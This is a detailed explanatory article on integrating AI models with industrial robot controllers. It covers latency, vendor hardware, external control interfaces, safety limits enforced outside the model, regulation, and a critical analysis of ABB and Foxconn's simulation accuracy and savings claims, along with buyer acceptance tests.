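A foundation model may not solve the problem of a shifted robot camera. Skild's published tests of S1 moved objects by up to 30 cm, swapped them for others and changed the lighting, but didn't shift the robot's camera. Its demonstration videos can be filmed from a different viewpoint, but this applies only to the camera filming the person. A buyer can test the effect in an afternoon by turning the robot's camera one degree and counting the failures. A printed marker fixed to the tray also helps in daily use, because the cell can stop automatically when the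 marker is more than a few pixels from its usual place in the image.

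## Running AI models on the robot controller

A vision model that reliably finds clips in test photographs must also find them in the factory while the arm is moving. Its output is delayed and sometimes wrong, and the arm is strong enough to injure someone. Engineers therefore usually divide the work between the model, the robot's ordinary motion controller and a separate safety system.

The model takes in camera images and outputs a target, such as a grasp position or a short run of movements. The motion controller turns the target into joint movements. The safety system monitors the arm's speed, position and sometimes force, and stops the motors if any of these values exceeds a set limit.

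Nvidia's robot model is much slower than the robot's controller. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, the model takes 39.9 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Thor to turn camera images into movements, or about 25 outputs a second. Universal Robots' *UR10e technical details* (2020) gives that arm's control frequency as 500 Hz, or one cycle every 2 milliseconds. Such an arm would go through about 20 control cycles for each model output, and something has to fill in the positions between outputs.

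The controller is also deterministic, meaning it finishes each calculation within a fixed time. An AI model may take 40 milliseconds for one calculation and 60 for the next. If the model sends a target late, the arm keeps moving on old information until the target arrives, unless the controller slows it down.

Software affects the delay as much as the choice of computer does. Before Nvidia optimised GR00T N1.7, the model took 125 milliseconds on the same Thor. Most of the improvement presumably came from storing many of the model's numbers in 4 bits, and Jetson AI Lab reports no measurable loss in task success. A buyer should therefore ask how long the intended model takes on the intended module, because the module's advertised computing power isn't enough to work that out.

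### Picking from a moving conveyor

Suppose the clips arrive on a conveyor at 0.5 m/s instead of lying in a tray. If the model takes 100 milliseconds to locate a clip, the clip moves 50 mm in that time, two and a half times its own length. Even at 40 milliseconds, it moves 20 mm, and the gripper misses it.

Inference is only part of the delay. A five-megapixel greyscale image contains about 40 million bits, so it takes at least 40 milliseconds to cross the gigabit Ethernet link that many industrial cameras use. A faster AI computer would not shorten this transfer, but sending only the quarter of the image that shows the belt would cut it to 10 milliseconds.

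The simplest correction is to predict where the clip will be. If it was at x₀ when the camera took the picture, and the belt moves at speed v, then after a time t it is at

x = x₀ + vt

Here t has to include all the time until the gripper closes. If the arm needs another 0.7 seconds to reach the clip after the model has finished, the clip moves 400 mm in total. If the belt runs 2 per cent faster than the engineer assumed, the clip will be 8 mm past the predicted place, which is more than the clip's width.

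Conveyor tracking avoids this error by measuring the belt's movement with an encoder, a sensor that counts small steps of rotation. The controller stores the count n₀ at the moment of exposure and keeps updating the clip's position from the current count n:

x = x₀ + k(n − n₀)

where k is the belt travel per count. The belt can now speed up or stop without spoiling the pick, and the model's delay hardly matters as long as the camera is far enough upstream. But if the controller stores the count when the model's answer arrives, instead of when the camera takes the picture, the full 50 mm error comes back. An engineer can test for this by running the belt at two speeds. If the gripper's error grows with the speed, the timing is wrong.

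An encoder measures only the belt's movement, so it doesn't help when a bottle rolls or a part swings from a hook. The system then has to estimate the part's speed from several images. If each measured position can be off by 0.5 mm, a speed calculated from two images taken 40 milliseconds apart can be off by 25 mm/s, which adds 2.5 mm of error over the next 100 milliseconds. Averaging over more images reduces this error if the part moves steadily.

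Models that output a sequence of movements need a similar correction. If the movements are 20 milliseconds apart and the model took 40 milliseconds to calculate them, the first two are already out of date when they arrive, and the software should skip them.

### Which controllers contain Nvidia hardware

In March, Nvidia said that FANUC, ABB, Yaskawa and KUKA were integrating Jetson into their controllers. ABB Robotics claimed less in its own account of its plans, and Nvidia's blog post on the ABB partnership said ABB was only "exploring" the idea, which conflicts with Nvidia's March statement. The products these makers sell, whether released before or after March, are a better guide than any of these statements.

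Yaskawa has the most complete product. The YNX1000, the controller for its MOTOMAN NEXT robots, can hold two computers, a Robot Control Unit for motion and an Autonomous Control Unit (ACU) for AI. According to Yaskawa's *What is the ACU*, the ACU is a Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory shared by the main and graphics processors. It has four Ethernet ports, including one for the link to the Robot Control Unit and one intended for cameras.

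That should be plenty for a model that finds clips, but a robot foundation model would leave less memory to spare. Cosmos 3 Edge, which Nvidia introduced in July for running robot policies on small computers, has 4 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 8 GB, half the ACU's memory, and the camera software and operating system need memory too.

Yaskawa's *What makes NEXT different* argues that an embedded unit is better than an industrial PC beside the robot, because a PC on a standard network can add delay and jitter (variation in the delay). This argument is weaker than it looks, because the ACU also connects to the Robot Control Unit by gigabit Ethernet. The benefit comes from a short link that carries no other traffic, and an integrator could give a PC its own cable. Yaskawa has a stronger practical argument, because the ACU shares the cabinet's cooling and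 power supply, and the customer has one company to call when something fails.

Yaskawa Motoman describes the controller as including the ACU but, further down the same page, lists it as an "add-on option", so buyers should check whether their quotation includes it. *MOTOMAN NEXT* lists payloads of only 7 to 35 kg for the range and describes traditional controllers as still the standard for high-speed work.

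KUKA had shown Jetson hardware before Nvidia's March statement. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2025* reported that the company had unveiled a small controller, the KR C5 Micro-2, with a Jetson extension at a trade show the year before. KUKA's *KR C5 micro for iiQKA.OS2* now lists the small controller as "AI-capable with optional NVIDIA extension", and KUKA uses the same words for the larger KR C5. Neither description names the module or gives its memory, and KUKA sends customers to its online marketplace to check availability.

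Universal Robots launched its Gen 7 platform in Chicago on 14 September 2026, with three new arms, a lighter teach pendant and a controller called CB7 Core. The controller also works with the company's two previous series of arms. According to the company's Japanese announcement, *ユニバーサルロボット、フィジカルAI対応の第7世代協働ロボットプラットフォーム「Gen 7」を発表* (2026), it has 40 per cent more computing power than its predecessor and takes up 30 per cent less floor space. The new arms carry data, power and safety signals to the tool flange, the plate where the gripper attaches, so a camera there needs less external cabling.

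Universal Robots calls Gen 7 "AI Ready" but doesn't mention any Nvidia hardware in it. For edge AI, the company describes connecting an industrial PC or another external processor. Universal Robots' *Controllers* lists the CB7 Core's Ethernet ports and safety signals but doesn't mention a Jetson. The company's Jetson product is still the AI Accelerator, which it sells as a separate toolkit for developers.

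Some AI doesn't need a separate computer. Wessling (2026), in *Inbolt 3D vision runs on Universal Robots’ Gen 7 controller*, reported on 4 December that vision software from Inbolt, a partner company, now runs directly on the CB7 Core, where it previously required an industrial PC. On every cycle, the software locates a part and shifts the robot's taught path to match. This may be enough for a manufacturer whose only problem is that parts arrive a little out of place, and a large robot model may be an expensive way to solve that problem.

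FANUC has demonstrated Jetson hardware but has not announced a controller with a Jetson inside. The robot it showed in Tokyo, which avoids people, used a Jetson AGX Orin. In May 2026 FANUC replaced this with a Jetson T5000, a Thor module, and said the system's AI computing power had risen more than 7.5 times. Nvidia gives the same ratio for Thor and Orin, so the figure comes from the chips' specifications, not a test of the robot. It also appears to compare 4-bit calculations on Thor with 8-bit ones on Orin. If so, a model that hasn't been converted to 4 bits will gain less.

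FANUC said the upgraded robot avoids people "more quickly and smoothly", but didn't give a reaction time. The reaction time is bound to have improved by less than 7.5 times, because the AI computing is faster but the camera, network and motors take as long as before. For example, if the old system took 200 milliseconds to respond to a person's movement, including 40 for AI computing, making the computing 7.5 times faster would cut the total to about 165 milliseconds.

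ABB does not appear to have announced a Jetson for OmniCore, its arm controller, by early December 2026. ABB's *A New Generation of Robot Controllers* promotes OmniCore's connections to sensors, cameras and conveyors, so a customer can attach an AI computer from any supplier. But customers could already do that before March, and it isn't the integration Nvidia described.

| Maker | Nvidia hardware for its arms | Status, early December 2026 |
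|---|---|---|
| Yaskawa | Jetson Orin NX inside the YNX1000 | On sale, MOTOMAN NEXT only |
| KUKA | Extension for KR C5 and KR C5 micro | Listed as an option |
| Universal Robots | Jetson AGX Orin in the AI Accelerator | On sale as a separate kit |
| FANUC | Jetson T5000 | Demonstrated |
| ABB Robotics | None announced for OmniCore | Under assessment in March |

Cheaper hardware may change this. In July Nvidia announced two smaller Thor modules, the T3000 and T2000, and named industrial arms among the uses for the T2000. The T3000 is about half the size of the T5000 and needs about half the power, which matters in a cramped controller cabinet. Nvidia expects both to be available in the first quarter of 2027, so a robot maker designing a new controller has a reason to wait for them.

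### How an outside program steers the arm

A Jetson beside the robot can control it only if the robot's controller accepts the Jetson's output. For most of the history of industrial robots, customers could do little more than write programs in the maker's own language. In March, FANUC America listed three ways around this limit for robots with payloads from 3 kg to 2.3 tonnes, a much wider range than MOTOMAN NEXT covers.

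One is Python, the language most AI developers use. A Python program can get a clip's position from the vision model and send it on as a target, and FANUC's motion planner then works out the path. FANUC is also using Nvidia's AI to turn spoken instructions into Python code. An engineer can read that code and test it in simulation before the arm moves, which isn't possible with a neural network's internal calculations.

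FANUC has also released an official driver for ROS 2 (Robot Operating System), a widely used open-source framework through which robot programs exchange messages. The driver translates messages between ROS 2 programs and the FANUC controller. Universal Robots also supports ROS 2, so a developer can reuse much of their software on both makes, although limits, tool data and timing differ from arm to arm.

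Streaming motion gives the outside program the most control. The program sends a continuous series of closely spaced positions for the arm to follow, rather than sending one target and waiting. A learned policy needs something like this to correct the arm's movement while a plug slides into a socket. But because the program determines the path, its mistakes reach the joints almost at once. If a policy's target jumps by 30 mm between two messages 10 milliseconds apart, the arm would have to move at 3 m/s to keep up.

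FANUC calls its version "ultra-high-speed" but doesn't give a message rate in the announcement. A developer needs to know that rate, how large a jump the controller accepts, and what the arm does when a message fails to arrive. The developer can find out the last of these in a minute by unplugging the network cable during a slow test move.

On Yaskawa's MOTOMAN NEXT, developers package their programs as Docker containers, which are self-contained bundles of software, and run them on the ACU. Yaskawa's developer documentation lists ready-made services that these programs can call for robot control, path planning, vision, AI picking and force control. According to Yaskawa's *What is gRPC*, developers mostly use calls with one request and one reply, plus streams for monitoring live data such as sensor readings. The request-and-reply calls suit a program that requests a path to a clip and then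 starts the move. A developer who wants to send new targets 25 times a second would need to ask Yaskawa whether any of the services accepts a continuous stream of them.

On Yaskawa's older controllers, a crash in a customer's program could bring down the whole system. Yaskawa says that containers keep a faulty program from accidentally crashing the robot's motion and safety systems. That is a real improvement, but a program that runs without crashing can still cause harm if a bad model sends the arm to the wrong place.

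Yaskawa's sample code connects to the robot control service without encryption or authentication. Sample code is often simplified like this, but a factory that copied it would need to keep unauthorized users off that network.

### Why the limits on speed, force and space stay outside the model

Safety engineers judge a protective function by how often it fails dangerously. Universal Robots says Gen 7's safety functions meet performance level d, category 3, under the standard ISO 13849-1. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and category 3 means no single fault may disable the function. Engineers can calculate this failure rate because the function is simple. Two separate channels measure the joint positions and calculate the speed, and the motors stop if either result is over the limit or the two results don't match.

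Nobody can calculate the failure rate of a large neural network from its parts, so developers have to estimate it by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a developer would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Running continuously, one robot would take 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand robots would take about four months. The developer would have to start again after retraining the model, since the new version could fail in situations that the old one handled.

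A limit on the arm's movement that is enforced outside the model works whatever caused the model's mistake. For example, the vision model in the clip cell might mistake a reflection on an operator's wristwatch for a clip and send the gripper towards it. A safety system that keeps the tool within the space above the tray stops the arm at the edge of that space, without having to recognise the watch or the hand.

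A movement within these limits can still be dangerous. An arm carrying a sharp steel clip at a permitted 200 mm/s can cut somebody. The safety system also can't detect a wrong grasp, so it won't prevent damage to the product. Setting the limits very low reduces the risk of injury but slows the robot, sometimes so much that the cell no longer pays for itself.

A common alternative is to let the robot move quickly while people are far away. The minimum distance at which it must start to stop is roughly

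S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot takes to stop, and B the distance it travels while braking. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and steady braking, S is about 0.77 m, before allowances for measurement errors and an outstretched arm. If an AI camera system needs an extra 100 milliseconds to detect the person, the distance grows by 0.21 m. Unlike a clip on a belt, a person can turn round in mid-step, so prediction can't safely recover the lost time.

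If FANUC's people-avoiding robot steers its arm around a person early, the safety system stops it less often and the cell loses less time. FANUC's announcement doesn't present the avoidance as a certified safety function, and customers shouldn't treat it as one.

### What the law and the standards require

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the cell layout. Part 2 now also contains the guidance on contact between robots and people that used to be in a separate document. Universal Robots says all its new arms are certified to Part 1 by the German testing organisation TÜV, but doesn't give the edition. KUKA describes both KR C5 controllers as "ready for ISO 10218:2025". These statements help the company that builds the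 cell, but they can't cover a gripper or an AI model that the robot maker has never tested.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment of self-evolving systems based on machine learning only if they perform a safety function. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a broader rule, reporting that the required assessment of machines with "self-evolving behavior" could capture any machine that runs on an AI foundation model. A model that chooses which clip to pick would normally not need the outside assessment if a conventional safety system enforces the limits. A learned camera system that lets the robot speed up when it detects nobody nearby could well need one. Keeping the model out of the safety system can therefore save a manufacturer an expensive assessment.

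Models that perform no safety function must still meet the regulation's general requirements. One of these is that the control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and space of movement. SiliconANGLE is right that the regulation leaves much open, including how to certify such a system. It is also debatable whether a model counts as self-evolving if nobody changes it after training. A manufacturer unsure how the rules apply should ask an assessment body before ordering the equipment.

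In practice, a company that wants a learned model to drive a robot near people should be able to show the following:

- A risk assessment of the finished cell, including the gripper, the part and the mistakes people are likely to make around it.
- Measured stopping times and distances, at full speed and with the heaviest payload.
- Measured forces and pressures wherever the arm may touch someone.
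- Limits that hold when the model's output is nonsense. Engineers can test this by replacing the model with a program that sends random targets, with nobody in the cell.
- A safe response when the model is late, the AI computer crashes or something covers the camera.
- A record of the model version that passed these tests, and a rule about who may replace it.

A high success rate in simulation doesn't replace any of this. In the GR00T workflow that Nvidia had described by September 2026, developers evaluate a policy in simulation and then deploy it on a Jetson Thor. The evaluation shows how often the robot completes its task, but a policy that succeeds 99 times in 100 might either fail harmlessly or hit someone the other time.

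### Nvidia's plan to use AI for safety

Nvidia wants AI to handle more of robot safety. When it launched its Halos for Robotics safety platform in June 2026, the company argued that traditional safety methods are inadequate once robots work outside cages in less orderly surroundings. That may be true of a humanoid in a warehouse, but a fence and a locked gate still work well for an arm that stays in its cell.

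Halos uses fixed rules, rather than AI, to make the final decision on whether to slow or stop the robot. In Nvidia's reference design, fixed cameras watch the work area and an AI system detects and tracks people and vehicles. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, dropped connections and images unlike those in the training data. Another program combines detections from several cameras and discards reports that arrive too late. The result goes to the fixed rules, which run on a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power supply, clock and connections.

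They can also temporarily switch off the robot's own protective sensors. Nvidia's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its sensors detect the trailer walls as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. If the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system switches off those sensors and lets the forklift work at full speed. It switches them back on when a person walks in or the image quality drops. The gain in speed is plausible, but a person the cameras miss has less protection than before. The safety of this approach depends on how often that happens, and Nvidia gives no figure for it.

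TÜV Rheinland has inspected the forklift example as a safety concept, which is an earlier stage than certifying a working system. Nvidia said TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the Halos hardware and software for "certification readiness". Customers can have their use of Halos checked at Nvidia's own inspection lab, but an outside agency has to issue the final certificate. Nvidia names 15 of the lab's more than 40 members, and none of those 15 is among the five arm makers.

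The safety island is part of IGX Thor, a separate product line that Nvidia sells for uses where safety matters. Yaskawa's ACU, Universal Robots' AI Accelerator and FANUC's demonstration all use Jetson modules. These modules run AI models, but customers still need the robot's own safety system to protect people.

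## The Foxconn pilot and how to read ABB's figures

Foxconn, the world's largest contract manufacturer of electronics, is piloting ABB's unreleased RobotStudio HyperReality on a job much like the clip cell's, but harder. ABB Robotics says the robots have to pick up a tiny piece with a delicate metal structure and fit it into a consumer device. The device comes in several variants that need different production methods, so engineers can't set up the cell just once. ABB doesn't name the piece or the device.

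Foxconn trains the robots in simulation on synthetic data, covering several production processes in varied scenarios, and then moves them to the line. Simulation suits a part like this because a clumsy grasp can bend thin metal, and there may be few real parts to train on before a product launch.

### What Foxconn has done and what it expects

In March, the savings from the Foxconn pilot were a forecast. ABB uses the present tense to say that Foxconn trains its robots virtually before moving them to the production line "with 99 percent accuracy", but it says that Foxconn "will" reduce set-up times and costs and bring products to market sooner. Nvidia likewise says that Foxconn "expects" to shorten set-up and avoid costly physical tests.

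The 99 per cent figure is less clear. ABB's sentence could describe what happened on Foxconn's line or how the method is supposed to work, and ABB doesn't say how many robots, parts or days of production the figure covers. Foxconn's chief digital officer, Zhe Shi, said in the announcement that "this level of accuracy and fidelity" had not been possible before in simulation and digital twins, but gave no figure for the production line.

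ABB has said little more since. AI Spectrum India's *ABB advances industrial AI vision with autonomous versatile robotics* reports that in June, at the Computex trade show, ABB presented Foxconn as an example of combining synthetic data with production data to keep improving a robot's performance. This suggests that the pilot has generated some real data and that real trials still matter, although ABB said in March that Foxconn would eliminate physical training and tests. The article contains no measured result. In its July announcement of the white paper with Nvidia, ABB mentioned "successful trials with selected customers" but did not name them or explain what counted as success.

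By early December 2026, ABB, Nvidia and Foxconn do not appear to have published the pilot's location, its production volume or its error rate.

One article that seems to fill this gap, AI CERTs' *ABB Simulates Industrial Robotics Automation ROI*, is unreliable. It reports that Foxconn's engineers finished programming 80 per cent faster than usual and told the trade publication Evertiq of a "remarkable alignment" between the virtual and physical cells. But Evertiq's *Foxconn pilots ABB–NVIDIA AI robotics platform for electronics assembly* (2026) contains no such quotation and no result from Foxconn. It reports only ABB's statement that the technology "could" cut set-up and commissioning times by up to 80 per cent. Somebody probably turned ABB's forecast into a Foxconn result, so readers who see the 80 per cent figure elsewhere should look for its original source.

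### What the 99 per cent could measure

ABB and Nvidia have described the same figures in different ways:

| Source | What the 99 per cent describes | What the 40 per cent reduces |
|---|---|---|
| ABB Robotics, March announcement | Accuracy in bridging the sim-to-real gap, and accuracy on Foxconn's line | "Costs", by eliminating physical prototypes |
| Nvidia, March blog post | Correlation between simulation and real behaviour | Deployment costs |
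| ABB, article on the three layers | Simulation accuracy, and correlation between simulated and real behaviour | Development costs |
| ABB, product page | Accuracy "from virtual training to deployment" | Engineering and production costs |

Accuracy and correlation are different things. In statistics, a correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. If x is the tool's position in simulation and y its position in reality, and both vary, the correlation is a perfect 1 whenever

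y = ax + b

for any positive a and any b. A real arm that always stops 5 mm to the left of its simulated position would therefore have a correlation of 1 and miss every part. ABB and Nvidia may be using the word loosely, to mean "agreement", but then they need to say what they compared and in what units.

The figure might describe motion, since ABB attributes the "approximately 99 percent" to its virtual controller. A 1 per cent error in a ten-second cycle would be a tenth of a second, which is small enough for planning a line, but a 1 per cent error in position on a 500 mm movement would be 5 mm, which is far too large for placing a tiny part.

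If the 99 per cent describes motion, Nvidia's software contributes little to it, because ordinary RobotStudio already includes the virtual controller. The figure would also be little advance on 2000, when a software executive claimed 98 per cent for the car industry's simulation modules.

The sentence about Foxconn reads more like a success rate, meaning that the robot does its job correctly 99 times in 100. That still leaves open whether the job is one step or the whole assembly. Suppose the robot carries out ten steps on each unit, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is

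0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90.4 per cent. On a line that makes 20,000 units a day, about 1,900 units would have at least one fault. If the 99 per cent applied to the whole unit, the number would be 200.

Retries could greatly reduce the number of faulty units. If the robot detects every failed step and a second attempt also works 99 per cent of the time, only one step in 10,000 fails twice, and about 20 units a day are faulty. But retries only help if the robot detects the failure and the part survives it. A steel clip would usually survive a bad grasp, but a delicate metal part might not.

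A simulation can also be accurate about a robot that performs badly. If a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of simulated attempts and 79 per cent of real ones, the simulation has predicted its success rate to within one percentage point. The engineer can use that prediction to see that the robot isn't ready, because it fails too often for a production line. A buyer therefore needs ABB to provide figures for both the simulation's accuracy and the robot's performance.

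ABB Robotics' president, Marc Segura, said at the March press conference that what robots learn in simulation "translates perfectly into the real world", according to Manufacturing Dive. That claim is stronger than any of the written versions.

### Where the savings would come from

ABB's March announcement gives the other three figures in one sentence: up to 80 per cent less set-up and commissioning time, up to 40 per cent lower costs and 50 per cent faster time to market. A footnote attributes them to "ABB Robotics analysis". ABB doesn't describe the analysis, so it could be a study of past projects, a calculation from assumed hours, or something else. The 99 per cent figure has no footnote.

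The words "up to" also limit what ABB is promising. If nine customers save 10 per cent and a tenth saves 80, "up to 80 per cent" is true even though the average saving is 17 per cent.

The baseline for ABB's figure of 80 per cent less set-up and commissioning time should be the hours a similar cell takes with the customer's current method. Many RobotStudio customers already use simulation, so a comparison with a cell set up entirely by hand would exaggerate what HyperReality adds.

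The count also has to include desk time. Suppose a cell used to take 100 hours on the factory floor and now takes 20, but someone spends an extra 50 hours measuring lamps, describing surfaces and checking the virtual cell. Time on the floor has fallen by 80 per cent, but total work has fallen by only 30 per cent. The change may still be worth making, because desk work doesn't stop production the way work on the floor can. A customer should ask for both totals. Engineers would probably save more time on the second variant of a product than on the first, because they can reuse most of the virtual cell. This may be why Foxconn's job appealed to ABB as a pilot.

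**40 per cent lower cost.** The table shows how the meaning of this figure has shifted between development, deployment and production, which are separate budgets. Production is often by far the largest, since it includes materials and wages for as long as the factory makes the product. Suppose a company spends €300,000 on a robot cell, including €100,000 on engineering. Cutting the engineering cost by 40 per cent would save €40,000, or about 13 per cent of the cell's price. A 40 per cent saving on production costs would be far larger, and ABB offers no evidence for it.

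ABB's explanation makes the figure harder to accept. In March it attributed the saving to eliminating physical prototypes. Eliminating prototypes can't save more than they cost, so a 40 per cent saving from this alone requires prototypes to make up at least 40 per cent of the budget. That might be true of a small budget for testing a new gripper and fixture, but it's hard to believe of the budget for a whole production line.

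To test the figure of **50 per cent faster time to market**, a manufacturer would first have to agree with ABB on when that time starts and ends, for example from design approval to first shipment. Work on the robot cell takes up only part of that period. If a product takes 52 weeks to reach the shops and commissioning takes eight of them, cutting commissioning by 80 per cent saves 6.4 weeks, or about 12 per cent of the total.

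ABB attributes the larger figure to designing the product and the production process at the same time. This could save many more weeks if a company now does one after the other, but none if the schedule depends on something else, such as a mould that takes 20 weeks to make. Much of the saving would come from reorganising the work, and a company could do some of that without HyperReality.

In June ABB added another goal, which AI Spectrum India describes as progress towards "near 100 per cent" overall equipment effectiveness (OEE). Factories calculate OEE by multiplying three fractions: the share of planned time that a machine runs, its speed as a share of its rated speed, and the share of parts that are good. A cell that runs for 95 per cent of its planned time at 95 per cent of its rated speed and makes 99 per cent good parts has an OEE of about 89 per cent. Simulation can help find a slow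 path or a bad grasp before production starts, but it can't stop a feeder from jamming or a delivery from arriving late.

The best evidence for any of these savings would be the hours and costs recorded for two comparable cells, one set up in the usual way and one with HyperReality. Foxconn is well placed to supply this because it could divide its device variants between the two methods. The same team shouldn't do all the conventional set-ups first, because the experience would help it with the later ones and make HyperReality look better than it is.

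### A test a buyer could run

A buyer can measure task success without knowing how ABB arrived at its 99 per cent. The test needs a real robot and real parts, and the buyer and supplier should agree on the rules before anyone sees a result:

1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose the parts in advance, from several production batches, and record the position and brightness of the lamps. Tests under other lighting are useful too, but their results belong in a separate count.
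2. **Define a failure.** For a delicate part, this might be a drop, a visible bend, a position more than 0.1 mm off, a cycle that takes too long or any human intervention. Decide whether a successful second attempt counts as a success.
3. **Freeze the system.** Nobody changes the model, the program or the camera during the test. After a change, the count starts again from zero.
4. **Inspect each unit independently.** The robot's own camera may miss the same error that caused the failure.
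5. **Set the number of trials and the number of failures allowed.** Otherwise it is tempting to stop after a lucky run or to keep going until the result improves.

The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If the robot's true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least p, the buyer needs enough trials that a worse robot would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all:

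pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

For a success rate of 99 per cent, this gives 299 trials without a failure, and for 99.9 per cent it gives 2,995. Twenty flawless picks at a trade show therefore prove very little. At ten seconds per trial, the shorter test takes about 50 minutes and the longer one a little over eight hours, plus the time to inspect the parts. Both tests cost little compared with a robot cell.

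However, a test that allows no failures is hard on the supplier, because a robot that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A longer test that allows a few failures gives the buyer the same protection and is less likely to reject a good robot.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show at least 99% | Chance that a 99.9% robot passes |
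|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and represent normal production. Neither assumption holds if all 299 take place on one morning with parts from a single box. A buyer can spread the trials over several days and shifts, within the lighting limits both sides agreed on.

Each product variant also needs its own test. If four variants are equally common and a robot handles three perfectly but fails 3 per cent of the time on the fourth, its average success rate is still 99.25 per cent. Testing the four variants separately takes 1,196 trials instead of 299.

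The buyer can find out what the simulation contributed by running the test as soon as the trained robot arrives on the line, and again after the engineers have finished adjusting the cell. ABB argues that HyperReality should eliminate most of the debugging, so a robot that reaches 99 per cent only after three weeks of it may be a good robot but doesn't support ABB's argument.

Segura told the press conference that simulation would replace "thousands of physical test runs". It may well do so during training, but simulated trials can't replace real ones for acceptance, because the buyer is also checking whether the simulation is right. A buyer who needs 99.9 per cent will still have to run about 3,000 physical tests, or count the first 3,000 units of supervised production.

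### Other robots that learned in simulation

At the 2026 Automate trade show, ABB demonstrated HyperReality with a real GoFa collaborative robot, which picked parts from a bin with the help of a 3D vision sensor, Bacidore reports in *How ABB and NVidia Omniverse fix digital twin blind spots*. The robot repeated the camera triggers, part detection and motion that ABB's engineers had developed in the virtual cell. Bacidore calls the software a "tech preview" and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the transfer from simulation can work, but not how often.

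WORKR, a Californian company that supplies robots to small and medium-sized manufacturers, combines ABB's arms with its own AI platform, WorkrCore, and trains them on synthetic data it generates with the Omniverse libraries. It promises speed and ease of use rather than the precision Foxconn needs on a very small part. Before GTC in March, ABB said that WORKR would demonstrate robots there that people could put to work without programming, and that WORKR's robots can learn new tasks in minutes. Neither ABB nor Nvidia gave a success rate.

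"In minutes" is also ambiguous. Nvidia said in its blog post that the systems could take on new parts in minutes, and a week later, in its GTC press release, that manufacturers could themselves deploy the robots in minutes. Teaching a working robot to handle a new part that quickly is plausible, but a new cell still needs a gripper, guarding and a risk assessment, which take much longer. A manufacturer could test the claim about new parts by giving a part that is new to WORKR to an employee who has never used the system, and measuring the time until the robot passes the acceptance test.

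Foxconn also has a separate project with Skild AI, which is easy to confuse with the ABB pilot. Skild AI is supplying the model that controls two-armed robots on Foxconn's Houston assembly lines, where server racks for Nvidia's Blackwell processors are built. Reuters' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* (2026) reports that the companies called it an early commercial deployment. Skild AI's description of the project doesn't mention HyperReality or name the maker of the arms. Any success in Houston would therefore be evidence for Skild's model and Nvidia's training tools, but little evidence for ABB's figures.

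Skild AI has described its task in more detail than ABB has described the pilot. The robot picks up and places a busbar, a metal bar that carries electric current, and then a part called a limit block. It drives 16 screws and then removes the limit block. The job takes several minutes, and in March people were still doing it by hand. Skild showed on video a robot completing the task and adjusting the drill when something in the set-up shifted. It said it had fine-tuned the model on a small amount of robot data, which need not come from a real robot.

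That makes at least 19 steps, counting each screw as one. If every step succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the robot would complete the sequence without an error in about 83 per cent of attempts. To complete 99 per cent of sequences without an error, it could fail only about once in 1,900 steps. Recovering from errors matters more here than in a short pick-and-place task, because a robot that can remove a crooked screw and try again doesn't need such a low failure rate. Skild says its model has learned recovery behaviour but doesn't say how often it works.

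The project seems to have moved forward since March, when Skild AI was "planning to ship" the model to the production lines. In August The Next Web (2026) reported that the model was running on them. In September Nvidia said the work was "already in action on the factory floor", although it also said the companies "are deploying" the model and called the screw-driving task a "demonstrated workflow". The robots have probably reached the line, but it isn't clear how many there are or how much of the work they do.

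Nvidia's September account gives no success rate for the Blackwell task either. Skild's figure of 66 per cent success per step for S1 comes from other tasks, so it can't be used for the Blackwell task.

| Project | Task | Latest reported stage | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn and ABB | Placing a tiny metal part in several device variants | Pilot | "99 percent accuracy", undefined |
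| ABB at Automate | Picking parts from a bin | Demonstration | None |
| WORKR and ABB | Learning new parts without programming | Demonstration announced for GTC | None |
| Foxconn and Skild AI | Fitting a busbar and driving 16 screws | In use on the line, extent unknown | None |

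## How FieldAI learns from robots at work on industrial sites

ABB has presented Foxconn as an example of how production data can keep improving a robot after installation, but has published little about how this works. FieldAI, a software company in Irvine, California, has described more of the process. Its software runs on robots that walk, drive or fly around construction sites, mines and energy plants, so its experience applies only partly to a robot arm in a factory cell.

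Ali Agha, Shayegan Omidshafiei and David Fan founded FieldAI in January 2023 with Justin Saeheng, who left the next year, according to Contrary Research. The company sells software, which it calls Field Foundation Models, for four-legged robots, humanoids, rovers and drones, all made by other companies. According to FieldAI (2024), the software plans the mission, for example by choosing a route and what to record, and the robot's own control system runs the motors. Robot arms that use a learned model divide the work in much the same way.

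A typical job is recording progress on a construction site. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* (2026) describes a partnership in which FieldAI's software guides Spot, a four-legged robot, around a site to do this.

### Moving through a site that changes

In the clip cell, the tray, lamp and camera stay where the engineer put them unless somebody knocks them. Boston Dynamics says that on a construction site, materials arrive without notice and half-finished structures change the surroundings from day to day. A robot that retraced yesterday's route could walk into a stack of plasterboard or fall through a new opening in the floor. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reported that small machines that do repetitive jobs have long been the most successful robots in construction, and these changing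 conditions help explain why.

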